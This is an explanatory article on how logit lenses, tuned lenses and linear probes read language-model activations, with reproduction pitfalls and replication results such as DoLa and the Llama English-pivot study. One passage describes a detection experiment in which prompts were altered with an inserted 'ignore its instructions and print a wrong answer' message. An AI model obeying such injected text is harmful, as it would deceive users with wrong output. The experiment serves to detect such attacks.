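# Replicating logit-lens and sparse-probe readouts in language models: fitting the tools and reporting negative results

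## What do a logit lens and a probe read from a language model?

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. To do this, it computes many intermediate values, called activations, which interpretability researchers study to find out what the model has computed and how. Two of their most common tools are the logit lens, which converts an activation into a ranked list of words, and the linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect one chosen property in an activation. The output of either tool, whether a word list, a score or a class, is called a readout.

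A logit lens and a probe both return a readout for any input vector. The lens ranks the whole vocabulary even when the vector is random, and the probe assigns a class to noise just as it does to a meaningful activation. A plausible word list or a high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the model until someone has ruled out the tool, the metric and the data as the source of the result.

### From text to prediction

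Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, and each layer then updates that vector using its current value and the vectors at earlier positions. *Week 1*, the opening notes of a Northeastern University course on interpretability, describes these vectors as a grid of states, with a column for each token and a row for each layer.

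The layers add to the vector and do not overwrite it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position when it enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The residual stream is the vector a transformer keeps at each token position, to which every layer adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far (the notation leaves out the contribution of earlier positions). In the largest GPT-2 model, the vector has 1,600 entries and 48 layers write to it.

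After the last layer the model normalises the vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. Next comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that holds one vector per vocabulary token. The model takes the dot product of the normalised residual stream with each token's vector, which gives every token one score, its logit. Softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

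$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token's rank is its place when a readout sorts the vocabulary by score, with the top token at rank 1. Softmax preserves the order, so logits and probabilities give the same ranks. Ranks ignore how far apart the scores lie, and for that researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

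The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. The order of the arguments matters, so it is not a distance. With $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, the divergence is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other (in natural logarithms). Checking a published KL value therefore requires knowing its direction.

### The logit lens

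In ordinary use the model applies its final normalisation and unembedding once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

This formula needs no fitting. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives it by writing the model's output as a function of $h_\ell$ plus the sum of all later updates, and setting that sum to zero. So the lens output is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the scores pseudo-logits for this reason. In the Northeastern notes, the text "Miles Davis plays the" decodes first to "thing", then "jazz", then "horn", and finally "trumpet".

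Authors do not always write the normalisation down. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) includes it, while Barez and colleagues give the lens simply as $W_U h_\ell$. The shorter form is easier to work by hand. Take a residual stream with only two entries, an activation of (2, 1), and a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Vector length | Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
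| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 0.245 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.090 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 0.665 | 1 |

Token C has the highest logit and the longest unembedding vector. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a longer unembedding vector raises a token's logit wherever the cosine is positive. C is also closest to the activation in angle (cosine 0.95, against 0.89 for A), but its length accounts for most of the margin. If C's vector had length 1, its logit would fall to 2.12, barely above A's, and its probability to 0.45. The token with the highest logit is not always the one closest in angle to the activation. With an activation of (3, 1), A is closer in angle, but C still has the higher logit, 4 against 3, because its vector is longer.

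Restoring the normalisation changes the result again. LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift turns (2, 1) into (1, −1), so the logits become 1, −1 and 0, and A becomes the top token. Two dimensions exaggerate the effect, because LayerNorm then maps every vector with unequal components to either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Still, a replication that omits the normalisation may get a different top token from the same activation.

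### The first findings, on GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The post's main example ran the largest GPT-2 model on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The readouts tended to start as nonsense in the very early layers, then become shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better guesses, though some phases were sometimes missing. After "aut", earlier layers favoured "oreceptor", but the final prediction was "oregressive". After "model with 175", earlier layers favoured "million", and the model never reached the correct "billion"; its final prediction was a comma.

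nostalgebraist also traced the rank of the token that the model would finally put first (not of the correct token). In most cases that token had already climbed near the top by the middle layers. There were exceptions. In a passage where the word "plasma" had to be copied from an earlier sentence, the model predicted it correctly, but the word's rank stayed poor until the last few layers.

The most surprising claim in the post, the first published use of the logit lens, was that the model discards its input at once. Measured by KL divergence from the final output, the state after the first layer already looked more like the output than like the input token. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring against the input as well, and Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence does not measure distance along a path. nostalgebraist added these plots, which weakened the claim. The jump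 after the input remained but was far smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

To show how the logit lens could fail, nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs exactly the computation of GPT-2 but rotates the vector at every layer before doing anything else. All the information would survive, but the lens would output nonsense because the unembedding works in the coordinates of the last layer. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not behave like this. Each layer only adds to the stream, which makes it easy to leave the coordinates alone, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work, and Belrose and colleagues report that it fails to elicit plausible predictions from several later models. Unreadable output from a logit lens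 therefore does not prove that an activation lacks information.

### The linear probe

A probe is fitted to the question. In the scheme that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out, a researcher starts from a finished model and leaves it unchanged. The researcher runs labelled texts through it, records the activations at some layer, and trains a separate classifier to predict the label from the activation. For a probe on tense, the labels would be "past" and "present". The probe is linear if it only weights and sums the entries of the activation. For a yes-or-no property it consists of one direction $w$ and one offset $b$, and it answers yes when

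$$w \cdot h_\ell + b > 0$$

A logit lens does similar arithmetic. Leaving the normalisation aside, each token's unembedding vector is a direction that scores the activation, so a lens on GPT-2 amounts to 50,257 linear scorers. The model learned these scorers for use at its last layer, and none were fitted to the layer under study. A lens therefore needs no labels and can bring up a word that nobody thought to look for, but it can only score vocabulary tokens. A probe needs a labelled dataset and predicts only the labelled property, though that property can be something no single token names, such as whether a statement is true. Unlike a lens, a probe may also learn the task from its training examples, so that its accuracy depends little on what the model itself represents.

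### Three claims that a readout may support

Researchers who applied the logit lens to a model translating from French to Chinese found English words in the intermediate layers. The Northeastern notes include a question for students about what this proves. The model may translate by way of English, or the unembedding, trained mostly on English text, may turn almost any vector into English tokens. Even if the intermediate layers do represent English, later layers may not use it. The dispute involves three claims that need different evidence: that the lens outputs English words, that the intermediate layers represent English, and that later layers use it.

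The weakest claim is that the information can be decoded, meaning that some procedure recovers it from the activation on fresh examples better than a suitable baseline does. This alone can be worth knowing. *What do your logits know?* cites experiments in which lens readouts contained facts the model was told not to reveal. But *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such tools to non-specialists, warns that later layers may overwrite a token ranked first at layer 10, so a readout is not a prediction of what the model will say.

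A stronger claim is that the model represents the information in this form, meaning that the direction or the vocabulary coordinates in the readout are also the model's own. The imaginary rotating model shows how the readout's form and the model's can differ. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a study of the language model BERT, also notes that the encoding a probe extracts is not necessarily the one the model relies on. Some philosophers require more before they call something a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria by Harding, who requires that the system use the information for its task and that the activation be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. The paper rejects the second requirement. Under Harding's criteria, a claim of representation includes a claim of use. It helps to test the two claims separately,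 because a researcher can compare directions without changing the model's computation but must intervene on it to test use.

A model uses information if that information affects its output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that probes can decode information a model does not need for its task. They built training data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes still recovered it reliably from the trained models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related gap for a probe that separates true from false statements. The study broke the probe's direction into features and compared two ways of choosing which to remove from the model's activations. Removing features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how they activate flipped the model's behaviour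 in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for removing the features best aligned with the probe.

Activations can also affect a model's output even when a probe recovers little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects by patching them, which means copying an activation from one run into another and observing the output. In middle layers, patching the positions of the objects flipped the answer, though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer. The middle-layer result need not contradict *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, which treats extractability as a necessary condition for use. That condition concerns what the best possible decoder could extract, and a given probe may fall well short of that.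 The patched positions may also carry some intermediate signal from which later layers compute the count.

### Reproduction and replication

A reproduction obtains the published numbers again with the same model, data and method, for example by downloading a paper's lens and prompts and recomputing its table. Someone who writes a new implementation and runs it on another model is attempting a replication, which tests the published claim again with new code, data or models. If a reproduction fails, the likely causes are a bug, a changed software version or a setting missing from the paper. A replication can fail for the same reasons, or because the claim does not hold beyond the original conditions.

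"Reproducibility" and "replicability" have different meanings in different fields, so a report has to state which meanings it uses. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Under its definition of replicability, new data are required, and new code alone is not enough. In computer science, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020, as described in *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. It now calls a result "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the same experimental setup. Documents that received their badges before the change keep the old wording.

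## How is a logit lens applied, and on which models does it fail?

Applying a logit lens takes only a few lines of code, but they have to follow the model's own code rather than a published formula. The survey by Barez and colleagues leaves out the final normalisation, as do two others, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). Code that follows their formulas literally won't reproduce the model's output even at the last layer.

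### From activation to logits

A transformer with $L$ layers (also called blocks) has $L+1$ residual-stream vectors at each position: the starting vector and the output of every layer. The output of one block is the input to the next, so the same vector can be labeled by either block. *interpreting GPT* numbers the blocks of the largest GPT-2 from 0 to 47 and plots their outputs, so its row 12 shows the output of block 12. The Hugging Face transformers library, a common way to load open models, returns a list in which item 0 is the starting vector, so item 12 is the output of block 11. A replication that matches vectors by layer number alone may therefore compare different vectors.

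Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward network, and both write to the residual stream. A researcher can also read the stream between them, or project the output of a single attention head, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes. A head's output is only one term in the sum that makes up the stream, so to measure how much it adds to the model's final logits, the researcher has to scale it by the normalisation factor of the whole final stream, not its own.

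Next comes the model's final normalisation, with its learned weights. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $g$ holds one learned scale per entry. Because the scales differ between entries, omitting them can reorder the tokens. In the earlier example with the activation (2, 1), RMSNorm ranks the tokens C, A, B without the scale and C, B, A with $g$ = (0.5, 2). *interpreting GPT* describes its activations as block outputs after layer normalisation but before the learned transformation. It is unclear from this whether the learned scale and shift were applied before the unembedding, so anyone reproducing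 the work has to check the accompanying notebook.

Another common error is to normalise the last hidden state twice. In Hugging Face's GPT-2 and Llama implementations, the last item in the list of hidden states has already passed through the final normalisation, while the earlier items have not. A loop that normalises every item therefore gives wrong logits at the last layer and correct ones elsewhere.

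GPT-2 ties its unembedding to its input embedding, using one matrix to turn tokens into vectors and its transpose to turn vectors into logits. As a result, the lens mostly returns the input token when applied to the starting vector, before any block has added to it. Llama-2 has a separate unembedding, and substituting the input embedding produces meaningless scores.

Some models then modify the logits. Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, passes each final logit $z$ through a soft cap:

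$$z' = 30 \tanh(z/30)$$

The function is strictly increasing, so it preserves token ranks, but it moves high scores closer together. Logits of 30 and 20 become 22.8 and 17.5, which reduces the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's from about 22,000 to about 210. A lens on Gemma-2 that omits the cap will therefore give correct ranks but wrong probabilities and KL divergences.

The first position in a text needs separate treatment because, in many models, its residual stream vector has a far larger norm than those at other positions. Later positions also attend heavily to it whatever token it holds, a pattern known as an attention sink. The readout there is a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary text, and including it can distort an average over positions. Some software automatically inserts a beginning-of-text token, which takes the first position and shifts every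 word along by one. A report should state whether the text had such a token and whether the averages include the first position.

### The check at the last layer

After the last layer, there are no further updates for the lens to leave out, so it must return the model's own logits. To check this, a researcher records the vector that leaves the last block, applies the lens code to it and compares every logit at every position with the model's output. The difference should be zero if the operations and numerical precision are the same, and only rounding error if the order of operations differs. Some libraries subtract a constant from all logits when they load a model. This doesn't change the probabilities, so in that case the comparison should use log-probabilities.

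| Condition | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The code omits the final normalisation or applies it twice | Logits differ |
| The code omits the learned scale | Logits differ |
| The code uses the input embedding in a model with a separate unembedding | Logits differ |
| The code omits a soft cap | Logits differ, ranks agree |
| The labels of the middle layers are off by one | Logits agree |
| The middle layers use different coordinates from the last | Logits agree |

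The fourth row is the reason to compare all the logits, not just the top token. The same comparison can reveal errors in a library that rewrites a model's code to expose its activations. *nnterp* (2025) presents a library that avoids this rewriting by wrapping the original Hugging Face implementation. It also gives different architectures a common interface and adds systematic validation.

The last two rows show what the check cannot detect. Running the same code on GPT-2, which has published readouts to compare against, helps distinguish a bug in the middle layers from a property of the model.

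### Why middle layers can read as noise

*interpreting GPT* describes an imaginary model that rotates its vectors. In the three-token example, leaving normalisation aside, a final activation of (3, 1) gives tokens A, B and C the logits 3, 1 and 4. If a middle layer holds the same information turned by 90 degrees, as (−1, 3), the lens returns −1, 3 and 2, which puts B first and C second. A later layer can still recover (3, 1) by adding (4, −2). The lens is wrong at the middle layer because it decodes the activation in coordinates that apply only after that addition.

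The lens can fail on real models even without a complete rotation between layers. Belrose and colleagues identify several ways in which middle layers differ from the last. The later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, and the final normalisation and unembedding are fitted to inputs that include it. The lens replaces this vector with zero, so they receive an input unlike any in normal use. In some models, a few entries also have very high variance at some layers but not others. For example, layer 4 of EleutherAI's Pythia 12B introduces two such entries. An entry like this can dominate the normalisation and shrink everything else in the vector.

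Even with those two entries removed, the activations still differed between layers, as shown by each layer's covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those of the layers before it. Because of this drift, the tuned lens fits a correction for each layer.

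### GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM

The first reported failure came within a year of the method's introduction. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* about a notebook applying the lens to other models, including GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's open models in the style of GPT-3. In a forum comment summarising such results, Aryaman Arora wrote that the lens worked fairly well on GPT-2 models of various sizes, but on GPT-Neo it returned extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. The lens did somewhat better on the larger GPT-Neo models, where a few layers were readable.

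A large offset shared by all the token embeddings may contribute to the logit lens's failure on GPT-Neo. In the 125-million-parameter version, the input embeddings of any two tokens point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.23 in the smallest GPT-2. Subtracting the offset removes nearly all of this similarity. GPT-Neo uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so its unembedding vectors share the offset too. An activation that points along the offset will then give the highest logits to the tokens with the longest vectors, whatever the text.

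The 2021 notebook also includes a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last block and skips only the blocks between it and the layer under study. Belrose and colleagues found this only partly successful. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, they saw no interpretable predictions before layer 21. To test whether the ordinary lens favours certain tokens overall, they averaged its probabilities across many texts and compared the result with the model's own average. The KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models.

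The lens failed differently on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of the layers, it often ranked the input token first instead of a plausible next token. Both models tie their input and output embeddings, so the lens scores the input token highly when the residual stream still contains much of that token's starting vector. This may explain the pattern, though other models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, do not show it to the same degree. Belrose and colleagues left out OPT-350M because it normalises after each block's addition, while both lenses assume that normalisation comes before.

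These results date from 2020 to 2023 and cover older models. We can't use them to predict whether the lens will work on a newer model, so it has to be tested on each one. Size and training objective don't explain the differences in results, since GPT-2 and GPT-Neo have similar architectures and the same objective.

### DoLa on ten models

The remaining cases concern claims that researchers based on lens readouts. DoLa, a method for making a model's answers more factual, is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers. If so, a token whose probability rises between an early layer and the final layer is more likely to be correct than its final probability suggests.

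At each step DoLa applies the logit lens to a set of candidate layers. It picks the layer $P$ whose distribution differs most from that of the final layer $L$, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It then discards tokens whose final probability falls below a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's, and scores the rest by

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \log \frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

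where $q_L$ and $q_P$ are the two lens distributions. Softmax turns these scores into new probabilities. If one token rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and another from 0.05 to 0.20, the model alone prefers the first, but DoLa prefers the second, because its probability has quadrupled.

Chuang and colleagues, who introduced DoLa, reported results only for the first Llama family. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten of the study's 36 models, drawn from seven families. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the news part of FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers a correct continuation of a text over incorrect ones. Each prompt began with six worked examples. For each model they tried four ranges of candidate layers and then six values of $\alpha$, and reported the best result, which favours DoLa.

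They also found an error in how the original study computed its scores. It summed $\mathcal{F}$ over the tokens of an answer as if it were a log-probability, without applying softmax first. A log-probability is never positive, but $\mathcal{F}$ is positive for any token that gains probability between the layers. Each such token raises an answer's total, so longer answers can score higher. On Llama 1 7B, MC2, the share of probability that goes to correct answers, rose from 0.41 to 0.64 under the original calculation. With softmax it rose only to 0.52, so about half of the published MC2 gain came from the error. The gain on MC1, the share of questions on which the model ranks the single correct answer first, stayed the same.

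The table gives the corrected results, each as the score without DoLa followed by the score with it.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85 → 86 |
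| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82 → 82 |

Llama 1 is the only model that improves clearly on both tests. Pythia improves on TruthfulQA but loses three points on FACTOR. Most of the others barely change, but Qwen 2 72B loses 0.17 on MC2, more than Llama 1 gained. The published effect therefore replicates on the original model, though it is smaller than reported, and is mostly absent on the others.

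To explain the failure, Da Silva and colleagues traced the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens through the layers. Both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer. They hypothesize that contrasting the final layer with an early one therefore does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. However, the measurement itself relies on the logit lens, and a lens that fails on early layers would also give low probabilities there. The result is evidence against DoLa's assumption that lens readouts show facts building up gradually, but it does not establish when the models compute the answers.

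### Does Llama-2 pass through English?

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found English words inside a model translating from French to Chinese. They studied the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

Each of their prompts had one obvious next word that belonged to one language. In the translation task, the model saw four words with their translations and had to translate a fifth. In the repetition task it had to copy a word, and in the cloze task it had to fill a gap in a sentence. For Chinese, they chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, which gave 353 translation prompts and 139 prompts for each of the other two tasks. They applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt and compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent.

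In the translation and cloze tasks, neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. The order was the same for German, French and Russian in all tasks. It differed only in the Chinese repetition task, where the Chinese word's probability rose together with the English word's or faster.

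The appendix extends the test to Mistral-7B, which behaved like Llama-2, and to Estonian on Llama-2-7B. Estonian translation showed the English phase again, but in the copying task, Estonian overtook English by the middle layers. The model never succeeded at the Estonian cloze task, so that task was uninformative. The original team ran these checks with the same lens and the same measure, so any bias in either would carry over.

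The measure is less reliable for words that are not single tokens. When a word could begin with several tokens, Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of all of them. For "flower", the sum includes "f" and "fl", which also begin many other words, so it can exceed the probability of "flower" itself. Only 13% of the Russian words and 43% of the German ones were single tokens, so the Chinese results are the least affected by this problem.

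The authors do not conclude that Llama-2 translates into English and then out again. They measured how much of an activation the lens can read at all, using what they call token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$. The numerator averages over the vocabulary and the denominator over all pairs of tokens, so a typical token vector scores about 1. In the 70B model, $E$ stayed around 20% until layer 70 of 80 and then rose to about 30%. Most of an activation in the English phase therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the lens. The authors propose that the middle layers hold language-independent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

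English tokens may also score highly for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as having longer unembedding vectors. In the 70B model, these vectors have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. If a token of average length has a logit of 20, a token at the same angle that is one standard deviation longer has a logit of 23 and about 20 times the probability. The published figures describe the whole vocabulary, so they do not show whether the English words in the test have longer vectors than their Chinese equivalents. Token energy removes the effect of length, but it measures closeness to the vocabulary as a whole, so it cannot show whether length explains the English scores either.

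Another possible reason is frequency, since a model trained mostly on English may favour English tokens whatever the input. The paper's own plot of the distances between activations and tokens fits this explanation, as it suggests that the middle layers raise the probability of English tokens as a group, not just the correct word.

Neither vector length nor frequency explains the whole result, because a general preference for English would not select "flower" from thousands of English tokens when the French word is "fleur". The lens evidently recovers the word's meaning from the middle layers, but it is unclear why the English version outranks the Chinese one. Comparing the vector lengths of each word pair, and repeating the analysis with all vectors scaled to the same length, would test the effect of length. Measuring how the same English words score on unrelated prompts would test the effect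 of frequency. If English still ranked higher after both tests, a researcher would then have to remove the English component from the activations and see whether the Chinese output changes.

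## How is a tuned lens fitted, and what does the fitting add?

The tuned lens is a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. Belrose and colleagues designed it for models such as GPT-Neo, whose middle layers the logit lens cannot decode. The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens, but some of that improvement comes from what the correction learned about typical outputs rather than from the activation it decodes.

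### The formula and the loss

Where the logit lens sets all later updates to zero, Belrose and colleagues first put in a learned constant vector $b_\ell$. They then add a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. The model's own normalisation and unembedding follow unchanged:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

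The paper calls each layer's map a translator. It is an affine map, which multiplies its input by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a constant. In the largest GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has 1,600 × 1,600, or about 2.6 million, entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took many more steps and a larger batch than training a translator, and often gave worse predictions.

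Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the translators. If $p$ is the model's final distribution at a position and $q_\ell$ is the lens output there, training minimises the average of

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)$$

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the token that comes next in the text. A lens that predicted the text better than the model would therefore have a higher loss than one that copied the model exactly.

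### The training recipe

Belrose and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Identity map ($A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell = h_\ell$) |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum |
| Learning rate | 1.0 with linear decay (0.25 if the lens keeps the model's last block) |
| Steps | 250 |
| Batch | 262,144 tokens per step, about 65.5 million in total |
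| Gradient clipping | Norm of 1 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 |
| Training text | Part of the validation set from the model's pretraining, in chunks of 2,048 tokens |
| Test text | 16.4 million tokens from a separate part of that set |

GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation set, so for these models the tuned-lens paper used the validation set of the Pile, a large public text collection. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors. A reproduction also needs the momentum coefficient, which the paper's list of settings omits.

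The translator starts as the identity, so a simple test of new code is to check that the tuned lens returns exactly the logit lens's output before the first training step. If the formula is implemented as written, weight decay shrinks $A_\ell$ toward zero. The released code instead computes the translator's output as $h_\ell$ plus a learned correction, so weight decay shrinks the correction and pulls the translator toward the identity. A reimplementation that follows the formula literally will therefore train a different lens.

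The results for GPT-Neo are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, because the GPT-Neo lenses kept the model's last block and the others did not. Belrose and colleagues tested BLOOM with and without that block.

### Results from 2023

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a lens assigns to the actual next token. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested, including GPT-2, on which the logit lens already worked fairly well. It made the most practical difference on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave plausible predictions many layers before the logit lens did. The paper shows perplexities only as plots, so a reproduction can compare the shape of the curves but not exact values.

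Using the logit lens, Halawi and colleagues found that when a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, readouts from earlier layers are often more accurate than the final output. Because the tuned lens worked on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, Belrose and colleagues could replicate the finding on them. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance at the last.

In applications, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens varied by task. In one test, Belrose and colleagues altered prompts for Pythia 12B by inserting a message that told the model to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They then tried to detect the altered prompts from how the readouts changed across layers. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random altered prompt as more unusual than a random normal one (0.5 is chance). With one standard outlier detector,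 the tuned lens scored 1.00 and the logit lens 0.61 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Both scored 1.00 on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the tuned lens scored 0.64 and the logit lens 0.70. A method that uses no lens and instead measures how far a middle-layer activation lies from normal ones did at least as well as the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks.

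Belrose and colleagues also found that a translator trained on one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest rise in loss. Code that mistakenly applies each translator to a neighbouring layer may therefore still produce results that look good. Lenses also transferred from a base model to a fine-tuned version. On general text, translators trained on LLaMA 13B and applied to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, raised the KL divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte compared with translators trained on Vicuna itself. On chat conversations, the two did not differ significantly.

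### The causal test

A lens could predict the output from directions in the residual stream that the model itself does not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues measured how much each direction influences the lens and the model. They erased a direction $v$ by setting the activation's component along it to its average over the dataset, and defined its influence on a function $f$ as

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h \left[ D_{KL}(f(h) \,\|\, f(h \text{ with } v \text{ erased})) \right]$$

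Belrose and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens's output, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased the same directions in the model's residual stream and measured how its final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influences on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

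They also compared how the lens output and the model's output changed when the activation was altered. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they replaced the activation's components along the ten most influential directions with components from a different text. The changes in the two outputs were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

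This is good evidence that the lens depends on directions that affect the model's output, but weaker evidence about the tokens in the readout. If a direction signals only that the next word will be a colour, erasing it will change both the lens's output and the model's, even if the lens prematurely decodes that signal as "red".

### What the objective rewards

If an activation carries only part of the information that determines the final output, the lens can't match $p$ exactly. The output that minimises the expected loss is then the average of the model's final distributions over all positions that share that partial information:

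$$q^* = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{information available to the lens}\,]$$

An affine map can only approximate this optimum, but training moves it in that direction. If the activation contains no usable information, the best lens returns the model's average output for every text.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to one of four equally common content words and 0.3 to "the" at each position. Averaged over positions, "the" gets 0.3 and each content word gets 0.175. A lens without usable information would output this average, so it would rank "the" first at every position, although the model never does.

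With partial information about the answer, the lens makes more specific guesses. If the activation shows only that the answer is a colour, the best lens gives each colour a probability proportional to how often the model outputs it in such cases. When "red" is the most common and happens to be correct, the readout looks as if the layer already encodes "red".

Readouts from Anthropic's Claude models fit this description. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the logit and tuned lenses with their own Jacobian lens, which computes its matrices from the model's derivatives instead of training them to match the output. On a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose intermediate step was Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer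 58 it showed only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, and intermediate words such as "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in its list.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token will come next, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. They chose these six prompts to illustrate the problem, but the tuned lens also recovered the fewest intermediate concepts in their larger comparison. The "red" example alone can't confirm their explanation, because the layer may already have contained the specific answer. Running the same question about planets of other colours would help test it. If the lens still ranks "red" first at layer 38, it is predicting from the category, but if it ranks the right colour first each time, the answer is decodable at that layer.

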